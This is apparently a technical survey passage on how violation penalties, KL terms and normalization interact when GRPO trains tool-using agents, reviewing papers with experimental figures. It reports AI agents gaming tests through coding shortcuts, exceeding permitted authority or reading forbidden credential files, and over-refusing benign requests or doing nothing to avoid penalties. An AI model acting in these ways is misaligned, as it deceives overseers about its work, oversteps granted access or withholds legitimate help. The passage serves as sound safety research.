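Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) encountered the combined effect of σ and β in *Plan-R1*, where they trained a driving planner with about 5 million parameters. The planner writes a trajectory as a sequence of motion tokens, so GRPO applies to it much as it does to text. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 for comfort, speed, progress and time to collision, but the reward drops to zero if the vehicle collides or leaves the road. After pretraining, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation.

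If a share a of the rewards in a group is zero and the rest have mean m and standard deviation τ, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = (1-a)\,\tau^2 + a(1-a)\,m^2.$$

Tang and colleagues prove that this variance exceeds $\tau^2$, the variance in a safe group, whenever a is below 0.3 and m is above 0.8, as they found for their pretrained planner. With a at 0.25, m at 0.9 and τ at 0.05, for example, σ is 0.39 in the unsafe group and 0.05 in the safe one. GRPO then divides the unsafe group's rewards by a number nearly eight times as large, so small differences in comfort in the safe group count for as much as collisions in the unsafe one. With their β of 0.1, the effective KL coefficient is 0.039 in the unsafe group and 0.005 in the safe one, so the KL term most strongly limits changes to the planner's behaviour in the situations where it crashes.

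In the repair task, the group of eight successes with two violations had a small σ and got a boost. *Plan-R1* differs because of what its other groups contain. A violation there removes the whole reward, and the safe groups still vary in comfort and progress. If the repair agent's designer added a small brevity bonus, groups that differed only in length would get a similar boost at the expense of groups with violations.

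Tang and colleagues' remedy, VD-GRPO, subtracts the mean reward and divides by a constant c, set to 0.1, instead of the standard deviation. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO at least doubles every advantage. Because they tuned β with that amplification, the KL term would have dominated if they had dropped the division entirely. With c at 0.1, the effective KL coefficient is βc, or 0.01, in every group. They say that c does not change which policy is optimal. That is true for the reward term alone, but with a KL term, changing c is equivalent to changing β.

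| Planner | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 85.6 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| GRPO | 88.7 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| VD-GRPO | 91.2 | 97.3 | 91.9 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the overall score but made collisions slightly more common. VD-GRPO reversed the increase in collisions but gave up most of the gain in progress. These scores are for driving among vehicles that replay recorded routes. Among vehicles that react to the planner, VD-GRPO also had the best overall score, at 90.0 compared with 88.4 for GRPO.

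Tang and colleagues varied β too and found that 0.1 worked best. A larger value kept the planner from improving on safety, and a smaller one let it drift until performance fell. They also report stable performance for c from 0.0001 to 0.1. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the balance depends only on βc, so reducing c a thousandfold should have caused the same drift as a very small β. Noise between runs or the optimizer's settings may explain part of the result.

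### Experiments that vary β on other tasks

Yao and colleagues compared KL placements on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five answers per group. The table gives the share of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination that each model solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 29.4% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with KL in the loss | 27.2% | 46.5% | 51.3% |
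| GRPO with KL in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 27.0% | 41.1% | 63.9% |

The ordinary KL term helped the mid-sized model a great deal, made little difference to the smallest model and slightly hurt the largest. FRPO was clearly best only for the largest model. The exam had 30 problems, so the smaller gaps are not meaningful.

Kaddour found a much stronger effect in a small transformer that had to reverse a sequence of tokens and got a reward only if the whole answer was right. With its KL term, GRPO ended with errors in 14.5% of sequences of length 7 and 27.6% of those of length 8. Without it, the error rates were 66.6% and 92.5%, and at lengths 9 and 10 the model learned essentially nothing. Kaddour concludes that GRPO stays stable under sparse rewards mainly because of the KL term. However, his runs made several passes over each batch of samples, which gives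 the model more room to drift between rounds of sampling. A small network learning an artificial task is also very different from a pretrained agent.

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to find the right button or field in a screenshot. After 500 steps, accuracy was 83.4% with the KL coefficient β at 0.04, 85.6% at 0.0001 and 84.7% at zero. They then multiplied β by each attempt's reward as a fraction of the highest possible reward, so that successful attempts had a stronger KL penalty. This raised accuracy to 87.4% at a β of 0.0001, but at 0.000001 accuracy fell to 77.5%. They attribute the low score to β being too small, but a coefficient of one in a million should act almost like zero, which scored 84.7%. A gap of about seven points between two nearly identical settings suggests that the differences of one or two points between other settings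 are unreliable.

Their scaling would also cause a problem with a violation penalty. A failed attempt that includes a violation has a reward of −0.2, which makes its KL coefficient negative, so training would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy on that attempt. Setting negative coefficients to zero would prevent this.

Only *Plan-R1* measured anything like a violation. The others report accuracy, and the β that is best for accuracy may not be best for preventing violations.

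### Training without a KL penalty

Recent recipes often set β to zero, as *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* do, so p no longer competes with a KL penalty. The optimal policy then never commits a violation that lowers the expected reward, however slightly, regardless of what the reference policy did.

Other things still slow the model's drift, though none of them brings the model back once it has moved. The clip limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, at least when training makes several updates from that batch, but the changes compound across batches. If each batch raised a token's probability by the full 20%, nine batches would take it from 0.10 to about 0.52. Groups with equal rewards produce no update. A small learning rate and a short run also help, as does training only a small set of added parameters, which Kang and colleagues did.

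The model's existing tendencies also persist to some extent without a KL term. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *AGPO* that lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability over the remaining answers according to how likely they already were. They made penalties for wrong answers dominate the update and found that this reduced the need for a KL term. A minimal KL term kept training stable, but omitting it sometimes gave better results. A violation penalty redistributes probability in the same way. A model that stops reading the credentials file makes its next most likely call instead, which could be running the tests or trying another forbidden file.

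Without a KL penalty, the model risks losing restraint it had before training. Suppose it initially violates in 0.1% of attempts, and violating raises its chance of success by 0.1. With the reverse divergence and β at 0.04, the rate of an unpenalized violation levels off at 1.2%, as in the earlier table. With β at zero, nothing stops the rate from rising toward 100%. If violating doesn't affect the chance of success, training doesn't push the rate up or down on average, but nothing corrects changes that arise by chance or from training on other prompts.

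Xu and colleagues' mathematics results show that reinforcement learning can weaken abilities even when it rewards them. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-try accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 63.1% to 76.2%. But with 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved 94.7% of problems at least once, compared with 96.7% for the starting model. Restraint that earns no reward has even less to keep it in place during training, though none of these papers measured restraint before and after training.

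A violation penalty can take over part of the KL term's role, but only for violations that the designer has defined and the detector catches. The KL term also discourages behavior that nobody thought to write a rule against. For example, if the starting model never emailed a repository's contents to strangers, a penalty on the reverse KL divergence discourages the trained model from starting to do so.

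## Setting the size of the penalty

Normalization and the KL term affect how strongly training acts on a penalty of a given size. But the penalty must still be large enough that violating doesn't bring the agent more total reward than complying. The designer can fix the size in advance, cancel the task reward after a violation, or let training adjust the penalty.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $s_1$ if it violates and $s_0$ if it stays within scope. With a reward of 1 for success, violating earns $s_1 - p$ on average and staying within scope earns $s_0$. Violating therefore stops paying when

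$$p > s_1 - s_0.$$

In the mixed group of eight, the gain is 1 − 1/3, which gives the earlier threshold of about 0.67. Separate normalization lowers the threshold only to about 0.58, so a penalty of 0.2 is too small wherever the designer applies it. If the detector catches a violation with probability d, the expected penalty is only pd, so p must exceed $(s_1 - s_0)/d$.

The gain differs between tasks, so a single p has to cover the largest gain. With perfect detection, a penalty above 1 covers every repair task, because a violating success then scores below 0 and a clean failure scores 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies similar worst-case reasoning to tasks with a reward at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps, after which the agent loses C at every step forever. Until then it earns at most $r_{max}$ per step,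 whereas safe behaviour always earns at least $r_{min}$. With a discount factor γ, the unsafe action is worse if

$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{max}.$$

The bound grows with H, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later.

A worst-case penalty is often larger than necessary. *ROSARL* (2023) instead looks for the smallest penalty at which the best policy minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state. It estimates this penalty during training from a learned value function. GRPO has no value function, but a designer using it could compare the success rates of violating and clean attempts at the same task. However, an agent may violate mostly when it is stuck, which would make the violation look less useful than it is.

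When violations add little to the task reward, a modest penalty should be enough. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalized rule-breaking calls in tasks where following the rules doesn't determine success, and normalized the penalties separately from the task reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and penalized destructive commands. Over five seeds, the model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. Its success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. But with success rates this low, a drop in performance would be hard to detect.

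### Choosing a fixed amount

In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) chose a penalty meant to outweigh everything else in the reward. The agent, a 14-billion-parameter model, assists financial advisers by calling tools that look up portfolios and market data. It could earn up to one point each for format, correctness and efficiency, and lost 10 points for breaking a regulatory rule, such as the ban on guaranteeing a yield. An otherwise perfect attempt that broke a rule scored about −7, while the worst attempt that broke no rule scored 0.

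Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was insufficient and that 20 brought no further gain over 10. Any penalty above 3 already ranks every violating attempt below every clean one, so the ranking can't be why 5 was insufficient. The paper gives no violation rates for these settings, so it is hard to tell how 10 improved on 5.

The agent's violation rate fell from 12% to 0.8%, but Liu attributes the improvement in compliance to a later stage of training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Compliance officers labelled the 2,038 pairs used in this stage. In one case, the agent speculated that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 was losing confidence in the market. The rule checker missed this unsupported inference, so the penalty was zero and a larger p would not have discouraged it.

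A designer can also calibrate the coefficient on the model's own attempts. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, did this for a penalty on long answers. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies an answer's reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, n_i/\bar n},$$

where $n_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar n$ the group's average length. Early in training, they measured how often a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length would keep a non-negative advantage. They then chose the largest α for which this held in at least 99.9% of cases. The result was 0.33. With α at 1, answers became much shorter but the model improved little at its tasks.

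For violations, the criterion has to be reversed, because the designer wants a violating success to lose its positive advantage. Suppose a group contains k clean successes, f clean failures and m violating successes. A violating success scores no higher than the group's mean when

$$1 - p \le \frac{k + m(1-p)}{k + f + m}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \frac{f}{k + f}.$$

The penalty p must be at least the failure rate of the clean attempts, which is again 0.67 in the mixed group. A calibration phase could record this threshold for each group and set p high enough to meet nearly all of them. If some groups have no clean successes, this procedure will set p to 1 or more. The threshold can also change, because a model that gets better at using stolen credentials gains more from reading them.

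### Cancelling the task reward

A gate avoids estimating the gain by setting the task reward to zero if the episode contains any violation:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } C_i = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } C_i > 0.\end{cases}$$

A violating success then scores 0, the same as a clean failure. In the mixed group, the clean successes get an advantage of +1.73, and the violating successes and clean failures all get −0.58. These are the same advantages as with a p of 1. In the group where the only success comes from a violation, all eight attempts score 0, so the update reinforces nothing.

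The gate does not penalize violations in an attempt that would fail anyway, and neither does ending the episode at a violation. Like a one-time penalty, the gate also adds no penalty for further violations. Imperfect detection is another problem on hard tasks, because violating still gives a higher expected reward if $s_1(1-d) > s_0$, where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the success rates with and without a violation and $d$ is the probability of detection. If a forbidden shortcut guarantees success and clean attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the detector has to catch more than 95% of violations for clean attempts to have the higher expected reward.

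OpenAI used a graded gate to train GPT-5. The reward, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes the reward zero, however helpful the answer is. A borderline answer with a safety score of 0.8 keeps 80% of its helpfulness score, so it can still earn a higher reward than a safer but less helpful one. In a controlled comparison with training that rewards refusals, this method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The comparison doesn't show whether multiplying by a safety score works better than subtracting a penalty.

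The helpfulness score also rewards a clear refusal or a safe alternative, so the model can earn reward while staying within the rules. A repair agent could similarly earn 0.1 for stopping and reporting that the task needs wider permissions. An honest report and a violating success would then receive different rewards, but training would also favor stopping whenever the agent's chance of a clean success was below 0.1.

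A gate with a negative floor breaks the tie. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains search agents this way, giving an unsafe final answer a fixed negative score and a safe one its helpfulness score. With a floor of −0.2 in the repair task, every violating attempt scores −0.2 whether it succeeds or fails. The mixed group's advantages become +1.71 for clean successes, −0.43 for clean failures and −0.85 for violating successes. In a group where the only success is a violating attempt, that attempt's advantage is −2.65, whereas subtracting a penalty of 0.2 from its reward would make it +2.65.

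*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) avoids choosing a coefficient in a different way. It defines a reward of success minus λ times the number of forbidden calls, but never optimizes it directly. One version samples several attempts per task and fine-tunes the model only on those that succeed without a forbidden call, so the model learns nothing about violations from failed attempts. Another version trains on preferences, ranking an attempt without forbidden calls above one with them on the same task, so the model can also learn from failures.

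### Letting training adjust the penalty

With a multiplier, the designer states an acceptable violation rate L instead of a penalty. Training measures the recent violation rate $\hat v$ and updates the penalty coefficient λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat v - L),\ 0,\ \lambda_{max}\big).$$

The step size η sets how quickly the coefficient responds. Suppose η is 0.5, the limit is 1%, the coefficient starts at 0.2 and 25% of attempts contain a violation. The coefficient then rises by 0.12 per update and passes the break-even point of 0.67 after four updates. If violations stop, it falls by only 0.005 per update, so it takes 100 updates to fall by 0.5.

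The limit applies to the average over all tasks, so an agent can meet a 1% limit by violating in every attempt at 1% of its tasks. At a steady λ, a violation increases net reward only where the gain exceeds λ, so the remaining violations will tend to be on tasks where the shortcut helps most. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, and every false alarm raises it until it reaches its cap.

Low violation rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 64 episodes contains no violation about half the time, and otherwise the measured rate is at least 1.6%. Averaging over recent batches reduces this noise but makes the multiplier slower to respond. A multiplier also does not guarantee that training reaches the limit. In Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment, training missed targets of 99%.

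Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found two ways a multiplier can fail under GRPO. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests, with limits of 10% each on harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests. Each episode was a single answer. A separate 4-billion-parameter model estimated how likely each answer was to be harmful or a refusal.

The first failure comes from normalization. Let $h_i$ be the estimated probability that answer i helps with a harmful request. The base reward is $1 - h_i$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda h_i$, so

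$$r_i = 1 - (1+\lambda)h_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(h_i - \mu_h)}{(1+\lambda)\,\sigma_h} = -\frac{h_i - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}.$$

The factor 1 + λ cancels, so raising the multiplier λ doesn't change the update. In Han's runs with this normalization, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers on unseen prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% without a limit. The factor cancels completely because the base reward and the penalty measure the same thing. In the repair task, the multiplier would still affect the update in groups with mixed task results.

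The second failure comes from a biased scorer. If the measured rate equals the true rate plus a bias b, the multiplier settles when the true rate is L − b instead of the limit L. Han's scorer gave a refusal rate of 18% on responses where the labelled rate was 2%, a bias of 16 percentage points. Meeting a limit of 10% would therefore have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which weakened the effect of the limit on harmful answers.

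Han corrected the scores with a map fitted to labelled training responses. The map preserved the order of the scores but brought their average close to the true rate. Han used the corrected scores for the penalty and the measured rate, but kept the original scores for the base reward because their finer differences helped to compare answers within a group. On 1,037 unseen adversarial prompts, standard GRPO gave harmful answers 8.9% of the time. Adding limits without calibration reduced this to 7.6%, and calibration reduced it to 4.8%, averaged over three seeds. Refusals of 100 unseen benign requests rose from 1.3% under standard GRPO to 4.0%.

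Errors in the violation detector can cause the same problem. If it flags 2% of clean episodes, the measured rate can never fall to a 1% limit, and the multiplier rises to its cap even if the agent never violates. If it misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, the multiplier settles when the true violation rate is 2%. The designer can estimate both error rates by testing the detector on a labelled sample of episodes before choosing the limit.

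### Comparing forms of the advantage

Han also compared four ways of computing the advantage, with the same limits. The table shows the share of harmful answers on unseen prompts for one seed.

| Form of the advantage | No limit | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, divided by the group's σ | 8.0% | not reported | 10.6% |
| Combined reward, divided by the batch's σ | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
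| Mean subtraction only | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

Only the last two forms let the multiplier λ work properly. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation σ doesn't cancel λ within a harmful prompt's group, but a larger λ raises σ for the whole batch, which shrinks the advantages on benign prompts.

Separate normalization had the lowest rate of harmful answers in every column where it has a distinct result. It also had the lowest rate over three seeds, at 4.8% compared with 6.1% for mean subtraction. However, it moved the model about twice as far from the reference policy. Han lists only one KL coefficient, which would weigh more heavily on the mean-subtraction runs, so retuning it might narrow the gap. Mean subtraction also benefited more from the limits, compared with its own result without them.

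The final multiplier from one run can be too weak as a fixed penalty in another. In another comparison, with a different scorer and a 10% limit on harmful answers, the multiplier rose to about 2 and settled at 1.42, and the model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time. A fixed penalty of 2 gave 8.1%, but a fixed penalty of 1.42 gave 12.0%, barely better than the 12.2% without a limit, so the early peak seems to have mattered. These are single runs, though, and in one of three seeds the adjusted multiplier reduced harmful answers by only 0.2 points.

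### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multipliers are unstable and guarantee compliance only on average over training. They keep the limit but charge a fixed coefficient λ on the amount by which the average cost exceeds it. With J for the expected task reward and V for the expected cost, their objective is

$$J - \lambda \max(V - L,\ 0).$$

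The penalty is zero below the limit and $\lambda$ times the excess above it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$ and some policy meets the limit. That policy incurs no penalty, so it scores at least zero. If $\lambda \ge R_{max}/\delta$, any policy that exceeds the limit by more than δ scores less than $R_{max} - \lambda\delta \le 0$. The best policy under this objective therefore exceeds the limit by at most δ.

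The theorem allows rewards as low as $-R_{max}$, but its proof assumes they are never negative. If they can be negative, the same argument requires a coefficient twice as large. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. In the repair task, keeping the excess below one percentage point would require a λ of 100.

Pandit and colleagues used smaller values in practice. With λ fixed at 30, all the responses they plotted scored as safe, but many became less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe answers, remained unsafe. This comparison changes both the size of λ and whether it varies, so it can't separate their effects.

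A second experiment compared the penalty on the excess against a multiplier, using both an existing scorer and a new one trained on absolute safety labels. Human evaluators judged the responses.

| Scorer | Multiplier: safe responses | Penalty on the excess: safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| New | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Changing only the scorer raised safety by 11.3 points, compared with 6.3 for changing only the objective. Pandit and colleagues took the prompts from their own dataset, which may favour their scorer. Still, the result fits Han's finding that measurement quality matters as much as the rule for setting the coefficient.

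### Why raising the penalty stops helping

Once p is well past the break-even point, raising it further helps little because of normalization. The table shows the advantages in the mixed group under ordinary GRPO.

| p | Violating success | Clean success | Clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.77 | +1.21 | −0.99 |
| 0.67 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
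| 5 | −1.69 | +0.91 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.49 |
| 20 | −1.73 | +0.66 | +0.54 |

As the penalty p rises from 5 to 20, the advantage of a success with a violation hardly changes, but the gap between clean success and clean failure shrinks from 0.52 to 0.12. With separate normalization, the penalty term keeps growing with p, but two other limits remain.

With ratio clipping, a violating token stops contributing gradient once its probability has fallen by a fraction ε within a round of updates, however large the penalty p is. With ε at 0.2, the limit is a 20% fall, although a large step can overshoot it. If each round ended at that limit, reducing a token's probability from 10% to 0.1% would take 21 rounds, and each would need a fresh sample containing the violation.

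**Optimizers** can also remove the gradient's scale. Adam, a standard choice, moves each parameter by

$$-\text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{u} + \text{a tiny constant}},$$

where m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and u a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and $\sqrt{u}$ by ten, so the step stays practically the same. Raising p alone can still change the direction of the update, but once the penalty dominates the gradient, a larger p has almost no further effect. Many training setups also cap the size of the whole gradient, with a similar result.

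A rare, very large penalty can slow other learning. With the common decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for u, a single gradient spike of any size moves a parameter by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step. But a spike 100 times the usual size raises $\sqrt{u}$ so much that later steps shrink to about 30% of their normal size and take on the order of a thousand updates to recover. This is mainly a risk when the designer subtracts only the mean, because dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the advantages.

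The choice of optimizer can affect stability considerably. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, rewarding only complete proofs. Three of five runs diverged with the optimizer Muon, and none did with a version of Adam. Adam was slower, taking about 19 iterations to reach 90% success, compared with 8.5 for the Muon runs that didn't diverge. They didn't vary a penalty in this experiment, so it doesn't show how large a penalty either optimizer tolerates.

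A large p also increases the harm from **false alarms**. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one permitted call in a thousand. With a p of 10, a clean 40-call attempt loses 0.4 on average, while an agent that gives up after three calls loses 0.03. Working on the task then has a higher expected reward than giving up only if the chance of success is above 37%. With a p of 1, that threshold is about 4%.

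When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. They recommend rewarding compliant actions as well as penalizing violations, and adding a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour so that training has some to reinforce. Without these additions, the penalty did not reliably produce successful attempts free of violations.

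## Checking the penalty in training runs

Normalization, the KL term and the size of the penalty all interact, so a designer has to check what a penalty does in an actual run. Four papers from 2026 trained tool-using agents with rewards that certain actions could lower. Tu and Tu penalized excess authority in terminal and database tasks, and *hacktrace* penalized coding shortcuts such as editing the tests. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, scored each episode against a safety checklist. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used a judge model to compare pairs of whole episodes.

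| Run | What the reward covers | Advantage | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and Tu | Whole episode | Mean subtracted, no division by σ | none |
| *hacktrace* | Whole episode | GRPO | 0.1 or 0.0001 |
| Loye and colleagues | Whole episode | GRPO | none listed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Whole episode | GRPO | 0.001 |

None of the four varied where the penalty was placed, and neither did ToRL, which penalized code that won't run. Their results show what episode-level penalties can achieve, but not whether call-level penalties would do better.

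### Least-privilege training

Tu and Tu gave each episode the reward

$$R = (0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H) - (0.75B + 0.20P + 0.12F_r + 0.05U + 0.05F_u).$$

The positive terms reward task success (S), sufficient evidence for the answer (E) and correctly asking a human for help (H). The agent loses reward for authority beyond what the task needs (P), for long or repetitive action sequences (U), for blocked actions according to their severity (B), for malformed or unsupported calls ($F_u$) and for forbidden reads ($F_r$). A success with full evidence receives a reward of 0.80. A forbidden read subtracts 0.12 from that directly and may subtract more by raising P. This is close to the running example's penalty of 0.2 on a reward of 1.

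Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained for one pass over 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 20 tool calls per attempt. An attempt counted as a safe success if the model completed the task with enough evidence and without exceeding its permitted authority. On a routine set of 206 tasks, the untrained model's safe-success rate was 61.65%, and the models trained with three different seeds reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%.

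Tu and Tu then tested the best seed on all 500 held-out tasks, where safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Successful episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all episodes. However, the 206 tasks used to choose the seed are among the 500, and the other two seeds scored about 11 points lower on them, so 98.48% is probably an overestimate.

Most of the improvement came from completing more tasks. Total success, safe and unsafe combined, rose from 68.9% to 99.3%, which accounts for about 30 of the 34 points. The agent also became more restrained, since the share of successes that involved excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. But Tu and Tu didn't train a version without the penalty terms, so the experiment can't show how much of this restraint came from the penalties.

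The agent also took longer to learn restraint than to learn the tasks. By step 500, safe success on the routine set had risen to 96.91%, completing 98% of its eventual gain. Successes with excess authority had fallen from 3.88% to 1.52%, and they fell further to 0.73% by step 1,500. Stopping training at step 500, when safe success had nearly levelled off, would have missed the last quarter of that decline.

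The training prompt included reminders about least privilege, so the model might have learned to depend on them. Removing the reminders left safe success at 97.63%, and a one-line prompt reduced it only to 97.39%. The rate of excess authority was more sensitive, rising from 0.73% to 0.97% without the reminders and to 1.46% with the one-line prompt. These rates reflect few events, about 12, 16 and 24 in 1,648 episodes.

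The restraint transferred poorly to an unfamiliar benchmark. ToolPrivBench tests whether an agent chooses a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do, including after a temporary failure. With the benchmark's default prompt, the untrained model chose the more powerful tool in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained model in 45.0%. A prompt that asked for least privilege lowered the rate to 41.2% for the untrained model and 37.9% for the trained model, so the trained model responded more to the instruction.

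Tu and Tu then trained the selected model on another 400 tasks, half modelled on ToolPrivBench and half from the original set. The rate fell to 38.1% under the default prompt and 26.7% under the least-privilege prompt. The number of scenarios the agent completed rose from 514 to 533 out of 544, so the rate didn't fall simply because the agent did less. They designed the ToolPrivBench-style tasks after seeing the model fail, so the result is weak evidence of generalization. It suggests that the model can learn restraint from the same reward in situations the original tasks left out.

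### Penalizing coding shortcuts

In the *hacktrace* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model had up to three turns to write a program that passed visible tests. A passing attempt earned a reward of 1, and the training software subtracted λ times a monitor's score, which rated how much the attempt looked like a shortcut on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 120 training steps sampled eight attempts at one problem.

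The table shows results on held-out problems for one version of the monitor, averaged over 8 to 16 seeds. A separate judge model classified each passing attempt as cheating or not. "Correct" and "mixed" are the paper's names for its two training setups.

| Setup | β | λ | Passes that cheat, without and with penalty | Attempts that pass honestly, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 10 | 85.1% → 4.7% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
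| Correct | 0.1 | 2 | 85.1% → 2.4% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
| Correct | 0.0001 | 10 | 91.3% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 27.3% |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 10 | 81.6% → 2.7% | 8.2% → 27.4% |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 1 | 81.6% → 29.8% | 8.2% → 23.1% |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 81.6% → 81.3% | 8.2% → 9.5% |

A later version of the monitor reduced cheating to between 1.4% and 3.0% of passes at λ of 2 or 10, and about 30% of attempts passed honestly. Part of the gain in honest passes came from code that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. Only 16 to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, still well above the 3 to 6% without a penalty.

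These results fit the break-even condition. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes still scores at least 0.5, while an honest failure scores about 0. If no attempt in a group passes honestly and the monitor gives every shortcut about the same score, dividing by σ also cancels the penalty's reduction of the shortcut's score. This could explain why the weak penalty had almost no effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a different monitor at the same λ reduced cheating to 52.5%. At λ = 2, a clearly detected shortcut scores −1, less than an honest failure. Raising λ to 10 brought no consistent improvement.

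With λ at 10, changing β by a factor of a thousand made little difference. The penalty may have been large enough to outweigh the KL term at either value. The table contains no run with a weak penalty and a small β, where the penalty and the KL term would be closer in size.

The raw pass rate can also be misleading. The figures in the top row imply that it fell from about 56% of attempts to 30%, even though honest passes more than tripled. A designer watching only the task reward would have thought the penalty was damaging the model.

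Longer training changed some of the results. At λ = 1, cheating fell from about 30% of passes to zero between steps 260 and 360, so the penalty worked, but slowly. At λ = 10, cheating stayed at 0.8% with the later monitor, but honest passes averaged 19.9% of attempts, down from 30.8% over the first 120 steps. The success rate is therefore worth tracking even after violations have almost disappeared.

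### Scoring whole episodes for safety

Loye and colleagues scored each episode on tool choice, tool arguments, final response and helpfulness. For harmful requests, tool choice had a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 0. For benign requests, helpfulness had a weight of 3 and the other parts 0.5 each. The total ranged from −1 to 1, not counting an extra penalty for leaving out the reasoning. An episode that didn't finish scored −0.5.

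Training used 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful, with eight attempts per task and at most four turns. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a function-calling benchmark fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, risk fell from 54.8% to 24.8% and accuracy from 85.3% to 82.5%.

The comparison runs are more useful for diagnosing a bad reward. One used a simpler rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests without calling any tool and using tools on benign ones. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a third model, this rule lowered the risk score from 37.1% to 24.6%, compared with 28.2% for the full checklist. But function-calling accuracy fell from 68.4% to zero, and two repeat runs with other seeds also broke down. Another training method lowered the same model's risk score to 6.9%, again with zero accuracy, so the lowest risk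 scores came from models that could no longer use tools. The simpler rule did not cause this damage in the two Qwen models, so a reward that works on one model may damage another.

Loye and colleagues also removed one part of the checklist at a time. Removing the part on tool choice lowered safety by 5.7 points and barely changed accuracy. Removing the part on the final response lowered safety by 12 points. Removing the part on tool arguments raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The part on tool choice is the closest of these to a violation penalty, though its effect on benchmarks of harmful requests may differ from its effect on an agent that oversteps during an innocent task.

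Agarwal and colleagues avoided setting a coefficient for violations. They sampled four attempts per task, and for each of the six pairs a judge model chose the safer and more appropriate attempt. A win earned 1 point and a tie half a point. If one attempt violates and the judge considers the other three equally good, the violating attempt gets 0 and the others get 2 each. After GRPO's normalization, their advantages are −1.73 and +0.58, whether the violation was trivial or serious. (The full reward also includes a score for correct formatting and a charge for length.)

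The judge reads the whole episode, so it can rate an agent that refuses immediately higher than one that stops after several unsafe calls. But GRPO gives every call in an episode the same advantage, so the timing of a violation can affect only the size of that advantage.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
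| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

Training affected the three models differently. Phi-4, which had been refusing far too often, became more useful but slightly less safe. Qwen3-4B completed many more tasks on one benchmark but refused more benign requests on another. A combined score could easily hide this mixed result.

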